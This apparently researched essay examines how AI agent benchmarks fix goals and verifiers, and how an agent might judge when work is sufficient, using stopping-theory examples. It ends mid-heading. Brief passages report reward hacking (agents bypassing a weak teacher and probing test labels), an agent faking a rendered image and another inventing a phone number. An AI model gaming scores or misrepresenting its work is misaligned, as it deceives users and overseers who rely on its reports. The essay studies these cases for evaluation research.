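# Measuring whether an AI system can choose goals and judge when work is sufficient

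## What does a benchmark decide before the agent starts?

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a command shell or a web browser. The tasks have grown from exam questions into jobs that would take a person hours, but a person still writes down what the agent should achieve, and a program still checks the outcome. A high score shows that the agent can do what somebody else has asked for.

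An experienced engineer or scientist also chooses what is worth doing and judges when a piece of work is good enough to stop. Most benchmarks provide little evidence of either ability because of how their builders design the tasks.

SWE-bench, long the standard test of AI programming, is a good example. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report faults or ask for features in public notes called issues. A contributor answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues made 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Most results now refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that, according to the SWE-bench website, human annotators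 checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. The top score on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had reached 97.0% by September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

### One task taken apart

The task scikit-learn-13328 concerns a machine-learning library. The library's HuberRegressor tool fits a line to data while limiting the effect of a few extreme values. A user found that the tool crashed when given true/false values instead of numbers.

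The issue text supplies the goal. The user described the crash, gave code that reproduces it, and stated the result they expected, which was that the tool should convert true/false values to decimal numbers, as a sister tool in the same library already does. An agent that receives this text does not have to notice the fault, decide whether it is worth fixing, or work out how the tool should behave after the repair. People made those decisions years ago, when the user reported the crash, a contributor fixed it, and the maintainers merged the fix. Jimenez and colleagues then kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, so every goal in the benchmark has passed through several rounds of human selection.

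The environment is the repository as it stood just before the fix, with the Python version and supporting packages chosen by the benchmark's builders. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, so there are plenty of other things to improve. But the tests for each task come only from the files in which the original contributor changed tests, which here is one file about HuberRegressor. An agent that found and fixed a worse bug elsewhere in the library would get no credit for it.

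The benchmark also includes a verifier, the program that determines whether the work counts as a success. For this task it consists of ten tests. One fails on the old code and must pass after the change. The other nine passed before and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey, defines the general case formally. The model receives an issue description D and a codebase C, and proposes an edit that turns C into a new codebase C′. It solves the task if every test in both sets passes on C′. This definition takes D as given and has no term for how worthwhile the issue was to resolve or how long the agent took to get from C to C′.

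The verifier also sets the standard for sufficient work. Claude 2 passed all ten HuberRegressor tests by writing a new helper function, where the human contributor had only passed an extra argument to an existing one. Jimenez and colleagues thought Claude 2's version clumsier, but it counts as solved. In another task, matplotlib-24362, a plotting library rejected 0 and 1 where a user expected them to work as false and true. Claude 2 added those two values to the accepted ones, while the human contributor rewrote the check more generally and removed an old warning. Both patches pass. A maintainer has to judge whether the extra tidying was worth the trouble, but an agent in the benchmark doesn't, because passing the tests is enough by definition.

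An agent can do what the task text asks and still fail the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SymPy, an algebra library, whose original pull request fixed three issues. The task text covers only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue correctly and failed. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Those flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up a sixth of the benchmark, yet the best agent now fails only 15 of the 500. This is probably in part because, as OpenAI found with earlier models, it saw some of the problems and solutions during training and so knows details that the task text leaves out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates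 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are also broken. OpenAI attributes this partly to the fact that contributors write the tests to check one particular change, which makes them a poor standard for judging other ways of reaching the same goal.

The last setting is the budget, which limits how much work an agent can do. In the 2023 experiments, a model wrote its patch in a single reply, so there was no question of when to stop. That question arose with agents, which can keep reading, editing and testing for as long as someone pays. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early scaffold for this benchmark. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Each task had a $4 limit, and when a run went over, the software submitted whatever edits existed. The research group Epoch AI sets a limit of 2 million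 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), not counting cached text, in its own version of the test, *SWE-bench Verified*.

Within such limits, the agent decides when it has finished. In EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the agent ends its run on a small version of the test by printing a fixed phrase followed by the patch. It cannot see the hidden tests, so it has to rely on its own evidence. The score reflects the decision to stop only when the agent submits something wrong. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) imagine two agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits at once, the other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests and reviewing its work, and both get the same credit. Cim and colleagues conclude that the final score does not separate the ability to produce a correct fix from the ability to recognise that the fix is complete.

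### Terms

A *goal* is the outcome or product that a piece of work should bring about. A *verifier* is the procedure, usually a program, that a benchmark uses to decide whether a result counts as success. An *answer key* is any source that shows whether each possible output is right; software testers call this an oracle. The hidden tests in SWE-bench are a verifier used in place of an answer key. They are usually a good substitute but sometimes a poor one, as in the SymPy task.

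*Execution* means carrying out work towards a goal that is already fixed. *Goal selection* means deciding which of several possible goals to pursue, and it can happen during the work as well as before it. Suppose an agent is assigned to fix a crash in HuberRegressor and discovers that the underlying weakness is in a conversion function that half the library depends on. The agent could fix only the crash, fix the function, or fix the crash and report the problem with the function. Deciding between these is goal selection, even though the agent began with an assignment.

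*Stopping judgement* means deciding from the evidence that further work is not worth the effort. It includes both abandoning a hopeless approach and accepting finished work, and how much work is enough depends on the stakes. SWE-bench measures execution. It assigns the agent its task, and although the agent must decide when to stop, the benchmark does not score that decision separately.

Stopping judgement covers only the case in which the agent itself concludes that its work is sufficient. A run may also end because a person tells the agent to stop. Whether the agent obeys matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't show whether the agent can judge its own work, since an obedient agent might not know whether it had finished. When a run hits the $4 limit, the software stops it, and nobody learns what the agent would have done.

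### Three levels of responsibility

People usually come to these decisions in stages. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on how much of its own engineering and research it now leaves to its Claude models, describes three stages. New employees carry out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button that has stopped working. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for instance what a team should build in the next quarter.

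The request about the export button could be an issue from SWE-bench. Claude also does very well one level up, where the goal is fixed but the model chooses the method. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

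In a more ambitious trial, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Although the agents designed every experiment themselves, people had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, two decisions that are also made in advance for a SWE-bench task.

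Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short at the third level, where it has to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and that this is true of both engineering and research. It sees this judgement as the difference between present AI and a system that could design its own successor, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it. A developer's view of its own models is useful, but the report gives no figure for this gap. It does give figures for merged code, successful sessions and speedups, all of which presuppose that someone has said what the work is for. The finding describes the models of spring 2026. Later models may have narrowed the gap, but it is hard to say by how much without a measurement. Such a measurement is difficult to build because nobody has a list of correct goals to score against.

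### Ability and propensity

"Claude chooses goals badly" could be a claim about ability or about propensity. Ability is how well the model answers when asked, for example, which of ten problems matters most. Propensity is what it does when nobody asks. An agent might rank the ten problems perfectly on request, yet start with the first or easiest-looking one when working on its own. A model with poor ability is unlikely to choose well consistently, and even one with good ability may not.

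The closest Anthropic's report comes to a quantitative measure is a test of ability. The company's staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a human researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each answer with the human's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's answer in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic says this isn't a fair comparison between models and people, because it selected moments when the human's choice had room for improvement. The test also doesn't measure propensity. Somebody else had set the problem, identified the moment for a choice and asked the question, so the results don't show whether Mythos Preview would have paused to reconsider at that moment if it had been deep in its own investigation.

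An evaluator can likewise test whether an agent knows when to stop by showing it a patch and asking whether the patch is complete, or by saying nothing and watching when the agent submits.

### Two agents with the same score

A pass rate can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. A software project has ten open issues, each of which would take an agent a day. One corrupts saved files, and fixing it is worth 50 points to the project's users. Another crashes a common command and is worth 30. The other eight are cosmetic and worth 1 point each. Agents A and B are equally good programmers, each with a 90% chance of fixing any given issue.

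A benchmark that assigns all ten issues to both agents will give each an expected score of 90%. Suppose the maintainers instead leave for two days, giving each agent its own copy of the project and telling it to do something useful. A works on the two serious issues, for an expected value of 0.9 × (50 + 30) = 72 points. B works on a misspelt label and the colour of a button, for an expected value of 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8 points, one-fortieth of A's.

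The difference between the two agents appears only when they pick the issues themselves. Weighting the benchmark by the value of each issue would not reveal it, because with all ten issues assigned, both agents would have an expected score of 0.9 × 88 = 79.2 points.

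## Which decisions do today's benchmarks leave to the agent?

Most current tests resemble the first half of that example, in which someone assigns the issues and counts how many the agent fixes. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, defines a task as an objective together with its constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for completion. Tests differ in how many of these the designer fixes in advance and how many are left to the agent. It therefore helps to ask, for each kind of test, who chooses the goal, what counts as success, how many resources the agent may use and what ends the work.

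| Kind of test | Who chooses the goal | What counts as success | Budget and end of the work | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with tests | A user or task author | The tests pass | The agent submits, or reaches a limit on money, tokens or time | Method, and when to submit |
| Office tasks | A professional who writes the prompt | Experts compare the result with a person's, or a model applies a rubric | The agent hands in its files | Method, and often the level of finish |
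| Freelance projects | A past client | People judge whether a client would accept the result | A critic agent approves, or time or money runs out | Method and quality |
| Unsolved maths problems | People who compile a list | A program accepts the answer | The agent answers, or reaches its limit | The whole line of attack |
| Research with an automatic score | Researchers | The score goes up | The researchers stop paying | Hypotheses and experiments |
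| Businesses | An operator who wants profit | Money | The trial ends | Products, prices and priorities |
| Open-world evaluations | The evaluator | An event in the world, plus a reading of the logs | The task succeeds, or the evaluator calls a halt | Nearly every step in between |

People choose the overall goal in every row. How much the agent can decide within that goal varies, and in some of these tests it can decide a lot.

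### Coding tasks and time horizons

Most programming benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, use tests to decide success, and a pass or fail result discards information about how well the agent judged its work. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-shell tasks. In one task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it beat a threshold. Seventeen other tasks work the same way.

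Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models and made the tests print the quantity they measured. Three of the models tied on passes and failures. On one task, where all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two achieved 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution. Pass/fail scoring gives the same credit to an agent that stops at the threshold and one that carries on to a much better result. Which of them judged better depends on how much the user values the extra speed, which a pass mark doesn't record.

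Benchmarks also leave the agent to decide how much effort to spend. Six of the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench log their token use. Among these, the agent that uses the most tokens takes 7.3 times as many in its median run as the agent that uses the fewest, although the benchmark cannot distinguish their pass rates. Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps rising as an agent improves on the reference solution, with a separate figure for cost. This would give agents credit for better solutions and lower cost, but a person would still have decided that faster is better.

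METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises results on tasks like these as a time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to figures Anthropic cites, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) already treats the measure as saturated.

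The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for the task. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model worked usefully for two working days, or that it could do so without instructions. A long task does require many smaller choices, such as which part to build first and which fault to investigate, and a model with poor judgement about subgoals would probably fail it. The time horizon therefore gives some indirect evidence about how well a model chooses subgoals, though the task author sets the goal they serve.

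### Work for a client

Office work rarely comes with a test suite, so benchmarks of it need another way to judge quality. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three such benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote for a prospective client. It uses a spreadsheet of prices and has to look up international standards. Experts then compare the agent's work with a professional's and pick the one they prefer, or call a tie. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won or tied 74% of the time.

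GDPval's experts compare whole pieces of work, so the agent has to decide what a good quote contains and how polished it should be. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, leaves less of this to the agent because each of its 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law has a rubric, a list of facts that a language model checks off. But Mercor fills the agent's workspace with irrelevant files and half-finished projects, so the agent has to work out which material matters, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task needs.

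Both benchmarks give the agent one prompt and collect one set of outputs. Brand and Burnham point out that people at work often go back and forth with a client or manager to establish the goal and what would satisfy it. Neither benchmark can measure whether an agent would ask a good question halfway through or notice that the client needed something else.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real commissions. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis, and on average they took 28.9 hours of human work and cost $633. The agent receives the brief and the input files. People compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

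Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to an overall judgement, on which the evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can recognise and reach a standard that nobody has fully written down.

The choice of projects removes other kinds of judgement. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires interaction with people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions make the projects easier to compare, but they remove the jobs in which a client's reaction or an early result would change what to do next. Professionals who had already finished each job supplied its brief, so the brief contains enough information to complete the job.

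The share of projects on which the best agent met the standard rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by the middle of 2026. Work inside an organisation may be harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The mid-2026 scores came from a setup in which the agent doing the work only partly decided when to stop. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a worker agent and a critic agent. The critic opens the files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Each project was limited to 24 hours and $50, with the cost limit raised to $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. The Center added the critic because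 workers tended to overrate their own output.

The resulting score measures the pair, so it provides little evidence of whether the worker alone would have known when to stop. An AI critic can also be too lenient. The Center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. To detect this, an evaluator had to open the 3D file and look at the model.

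The Center also tried to calculate a time horizon from these projects but could not, because success did not fall as the human working time rose. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some that take people a long time. A long time horizon in programming is therefore poor evidence about other kinds of work, even when a client has supplied the goal.

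### Unsolved problems

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI also looks for problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as a new idea.

The agent here can use almost any method. Nobody knows a plan that works, so it has to decide which approaches deserve more effort. But people have already chosen the problem. Mathematicians came to regard it as interesting, and Epoch AI then selected it because a program could check the answer. This requirement excludes questions whose answers a mathematician would have to assess, such as whether a new definition is fruitful.

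### Research with a score

The speedup test that Anthropic runs on each new model divides the work in a similar way. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which is a small version of the experimental research cycle. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times.

Anthropic fixed both the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test shows how well Claude searches for improvements and learns from its measurements. The test has no pass mark at which further work becomes pointless. In ordinary engineering, someone would have to weigh another day of tuning against the computing time it might save, and code that will run only once might not be worth tuning.

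The project on weak and strong models, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gave agents more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, treat the problem as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They call the share of the gap that a method closes the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's result with the weak teacher − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct answers − weak model's result)

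Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. A training method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model as its teacher has a PGR of 0.5. In the experiment, both models were small and openly available, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer.

The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own computing environment, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR score each time. The efforts were not equal, since the agents worked about 89 hours each and could invent new methods instead of tuning known ones.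 Even so, the gap is large, and the agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

The agents in Wen and colleagues' study designed the experiments and chose what to try after each result. They performed worse when given a fixed workflow. Without one, they tended to run a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run, which is a sensible way to judge how much work the idea deserves. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but this worked much worse than letting the agents develop ideas as they went.

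The agents were weaker at trying different approaches. In the main experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few kinds of method and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human figure. Each agent, working separately, may have seen a popular approach as its best choice. The team needed someone to assign different directions, and in the main experiment a person did this.

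The agents also pursued the score in ways the researchers had not intended. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. Others changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. These agents were good at raising the score, but the research was meant to learn something about supervision, and people had to notice when a higher score did not serve that purpose.

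On new datasets, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 for maths but 0.47 for coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size model, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and that most problems in the field are less clear-cut.

Drawing on the project, Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Wen and colleagues add that if taste means only picking directions that end in good results, diversity might achieve the same thing. The experiment supports this for problems where every attempt gets a quick and fairly trustworthy score. Without such a score, someone has to judge the results, and more attempts leave more to judge. Deciding which problem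 deserves $18,000 also takes this kind of judgement, and people made that decision before the experiment began.

Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on several public benchmarks for failures such as deception. Claude was again free to choose the methods, but people had supplied the benchmarks.

### Businesses and open-world evaluations

Running a business leaves more of the goal for the agent to decide. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine and tries to make money. As part of the test, the agent chooses its own subgoals, such as which products to sell and which suppliers to call. Because the business is simulated, different models can start from the same position.

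Some agents have run real shops. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's office from June 2025. Claude handled stock, prices and customers, but had trouble with priorities and with people who manipulated it. In a later phase, an agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. Anthropic's follow-up reported a profit each week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still got the agent to give everything away. Andon Labs has since given another agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it chooses the products, designs the brand and hires staff.

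Of the tests here, these trials come closest to testing goal selection, but profit measures it only roughly. A shop can lose money because the agent stocked the wrong things, ordered the right things badly, or let a customer talk it into a discount. Identifying the cause requires reviewing the agent's decisions one by one. The agent also assumes that the shop is worth running, whereas a human owner might conclude after a month that it isn't and close it.

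Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a test on one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, in which people assess the agent by studying what it did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first such evaluation, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and deal with the review. The researchers told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help.

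The agent got the app published but made two errors. It forgot where it had stored some login details, so a person had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking the app's status. During the run, it changed its approach without being told to and cut its costs sharply. Recording only that the agent passed would have left out both the waste and the correction, which are evidence of how it judges what effort is worthwhile.

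The method's weakness is the choice of task. Evaluators tend to pick impressive tasks that they can recognise as finished, such as putting an app in a store or building a compiler that passes existing test suites. These are also the tasks on which an agent can most easily judge its own progress. One case that Kapoor and colleagues survey shows how much the choice of task matters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the task when working alone, but one succeeded when a person guided the work.

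Reporting only the guided run would have left a very different impression, as would trying several tasks and publishing only the one that worked. Kapoor and colleagues say their evaluations look for the upper limit of what agents can do and are unsuited to comparing models. They also intend to publish their plans, which would make it harder to omit a failed task unnoticed.

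## When is work good enough to stop?

In the App Store trial, the agent spent most of its $1,000 checking whether Apple had finished reviewing the app. Whether that was too much depends on what each check cost and what it was likely to gain. On any task, an agent should continue while the expected gain from the next step is greater than its cost. When it no longer is, the agent should stop, and the work is sufficient even if it still contains faults.

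The downsides of a step include the money spent, the delay and the other work the agent could have done. The expected gain is the chance that the step will improve the result, multiplied by the improvement's value. A fault in a hospital's dosing software is worth far more effort to find than the same fault in a script that someone will run once.

### A program that may contain a defect

Suppose an agent has written a program with a 20% chance of containing a defect. A check costs 2 units and, if there is a defect, finds it half the time. Repairs are free. Shipping a defective program costs its users 15 units.

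The first check has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of finding a defect, so on average it saves 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 units it uses. The agent should ship the program unchecked and accept a one-in-five chance that it is defective.

Now suppose a shipped defect costs 50 units. The first check saves 5 units on average, so it is worth running. If it finds the defect, the agent repairs it and ships the program. If it finds nothing, a defect has become less likely, but the check might have missed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance:

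chance of a defect after one clean check = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111

The numerator is the chance that a defect exists and the check missed it. The denominator adds the 0.8 chance that there was no defect. A second check is therefore worth 0.111 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.78 units, which still exceeds its cost. After a second clean check, the chance of a defect is 0.05 ÷ 0.85 = 0.059. A third check would gain only 1.47 units, less than its cost, so the agent should stop.

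| Clean checks so far | Chance that a defect remains | Gain from the next check if a defect costs 15 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.50 | 5.00 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 0.83 | 2.78 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 0.44 | 1.47 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.23 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.12 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

If the penalty for shipping a defect is 500 units, another check is worth the 2 units it uses until five checks have come back clean. The program and the checks are the same in all three cases, but the work is sufficient after zero, two or five clean checks, depending on the penalty for a defect.

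Running too many or too few checks can substantially raise the average total loss, which counts both the checks and the harm from any defect that gets through. At stakes of 50, this loss is 10 units with no checks, 6.3 if the agent stops after two clean checks, and 9.1 if it stops after five. Requiring five instead of two therefore loses about three-quarters of the benefit of checking. At stakes of 500, the average loss is 11.9 units if the agent stops after five clean checks and 28.8 if it stops after two.

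Benchmarks rarely specify the stakes. The HuberRegressor task, for instance, gives no information about how many people rely on the tool or how much a faulty repair would harm them. Most benchmarks don't penalize effort either. Under a $4 limit, extra checks don't lower the score unless the money runs out, so an agent trained only to get the highest score has no reason to stop early, even though a user paying for the tokens does.

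The calculation also depends on accurate estimates. If the agent puts the chance of a defect at 2% when it is really 20%, then at stakes of 50 it will value the first check at half a unit and ship without running it. The Center for AI Safety gave its worker agents a critic because of this kind of overconfidence. The calculation also assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the defect. An agent that runs an identical test twice usually learns nothing from the second run, so the chance of a defect stays at 11.1% however many times it repeats the test.

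Looking one step ahead is enough in this example because each clean check makes the next one less valuable. It can mislead when a step is useful only in combination with later ones. Suppose setting up a test environment takes 2 units, and running a test there takes another 2 and is certain to find any defect. The set-up finds nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will never do it. Yet at stakes of 50, the two steps together take 4 units and prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10.

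### Aspiration levels

Mathematicians call this kind of decision an optimal stopping problem. Options or evidence arrive one at a time, waiting for more has a downside, and the decision-maker has to choose when to stop.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described someone selling a house who regards any price of at least $15,000 as acceptable and anything lower as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. A seller who takes the first offer that reaches it is satisficing, Simon's later term for choosing the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

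An obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. If offers come one by one, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, the seller needs only an acceptance price. He also pointed out that dividing offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation when extra money beyond a certain point adds little.

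That leaves the question of where the acceptance price should come from, and optimal stopping theory can answer it if the seller knows enough about future offers. Suppose every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and each further offer costs $200 to wait for. A seller who holds an offer of *a* dollars has a (20,000 − *a*) ÷ 10,000 chance that the next one will be better. If it is better, the average improvement is (20,000 − *a*) ÷ 2. The expected gain from waiting is the product of the two, and the seller should be indifferent when it equals the cost:

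(20,000 − *a*)² ÷ 20,000 = 200, so *a* = 18,000

The seller should accept the first offer of $18,000 or more, which will take five offers on average. If waiting costs $800 per offer, the lowest price the seller should accept falls to $16,000. In this case, the best rule is itself an aspiration level, set by calculation.

Simon was interested in people who cannot calculate the value and probability of every outcome. Economic theory required this calculation, but he saw no evidence that people do it when making complex choices. Someone with a fixed aspiration level stops searching when a satisfactory option turns up, so they don't have to estimate the cost of gathering more information. Simon tried this approach on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to a clearly won position instead of scoring every line of play. There were about 10²⁴ legal variations sixteen moves ahead, and he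 needed to examine fewer than 100.

Like Simon's chess player, an agent repairing software usually cannot reliably estimate how likely it is to find particular faults in the next hour. Satisficing is then a sensible policy, but how well it works depends on the aspiration level. In the slow-query task from Terminal-Bench, that level is the pass mark the task's author chose, which may be far too low for a user who runs the query a million times a day.

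### The value of further thought

Much of what an agent does before it stops is thinking, which uses tokens and time but changes nothing outside the agent. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when a program should think more. In their book *Do the Right Thing*, a chapter of which Liu summarised in *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), they conclude that computing is pointless when the delay would do more harm than the computation would do good, or when the computation cannot make a difference.

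The second condition, that the result could change the agent's choice, is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent has two candidate repairs, which it values at 10 and 7. It could run an experiment that will show the first repair to be worth either 12 or 8, with equal chances. The agent would learn something but choose the first repair either way, so the experiment has zero value. If the experiment would instead show the first repair to be worth 15 or 5, the agent would switch to the second repair half the time. Its expected result would rise from 10 to 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 7 = 11, so the experiment would be worth up to 1 unit. Rereading a finished patch is often like the first experiment, because the agent is unlikely to notice anything that would lead it to change the patch.

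Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, use a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, to control how much effort a program puts into a problem, and they discuss its use in high-stakes medical decisions. In their account, the value of the agent's situation depends on the problem, the stakes, and the best action the agent could take by default. The default action matters because thinking is only worth as much as it improves on what the agent would have done anyway. They apply this to methods that improve an answer gradually, for which there is a best time to stop.

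The amount of work done between decisions about whether to stop also matters. Earlier programs that searched through possible moves evaluated all the moves available from a position in one step. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* argued that this missed some opportunities to discard bad lines or settle for a good enough one, and extended the analysis to the evaluation of single moves. A coding agent faces the same choice when it runs a two-hour test suite. If it looks at the results only at the end, it can't stop after the first failure, which may already be enough to show that the patch needs rewriting.

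### Finished work and hopeless work

An agent may expect little from the next step either because the work is already nearly as good as it can usefully be or because it is unlikely ever to succeed.

Suppose a repair is worth 40 units and the agent thinks there is an even chance that its approach can work. If it can, each attempt has a one-half chance of succeeding. Each attempt uses resources worth 3 units. The expected gain from the first attempt is 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 units, so the agent should try. With each failure, the chance that the approach can work falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. The expected gain from another attempt falls from 10 units to 6.7, then 4, then 2.2. After three failures, the expected gain is less than the 3 units another attempt would use, so the agent should give up on the approach, even though a working repair would still be worth 40 units.

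The arithmetic is similar to that in the defect example, but here the evidence consists of failures, and the agent has nothing fit to ship. It should report what it tried and that it failed. An agent that confuses the two cases may submit a broken patch as finished, or abandon a patch that needed only one more correction.

When to give up also depends on what other work is available. Horvitz and colleagues consider a program that can stop working on a problem either to act or to turn to a different problem. If the agent in this example could earn 5 units by spending the same effort on another issue, it should move on after two failures, because a third attempt is worth only 4. A benchmark that assigns a single task includes no other work to turn to, so persistence looks better there than it would in a project with many open issues.

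SWE-bench gives an agent zero whether it reports failure or submits a wrong patch and calls it correct. Reporting failure is much better for the user, because it keeps them from relying on a faulty patch. A test of an agent's judgement about when to stop would have to record why it stopped as well as whether its patch passed.

### Estimating the defects that nobody has found

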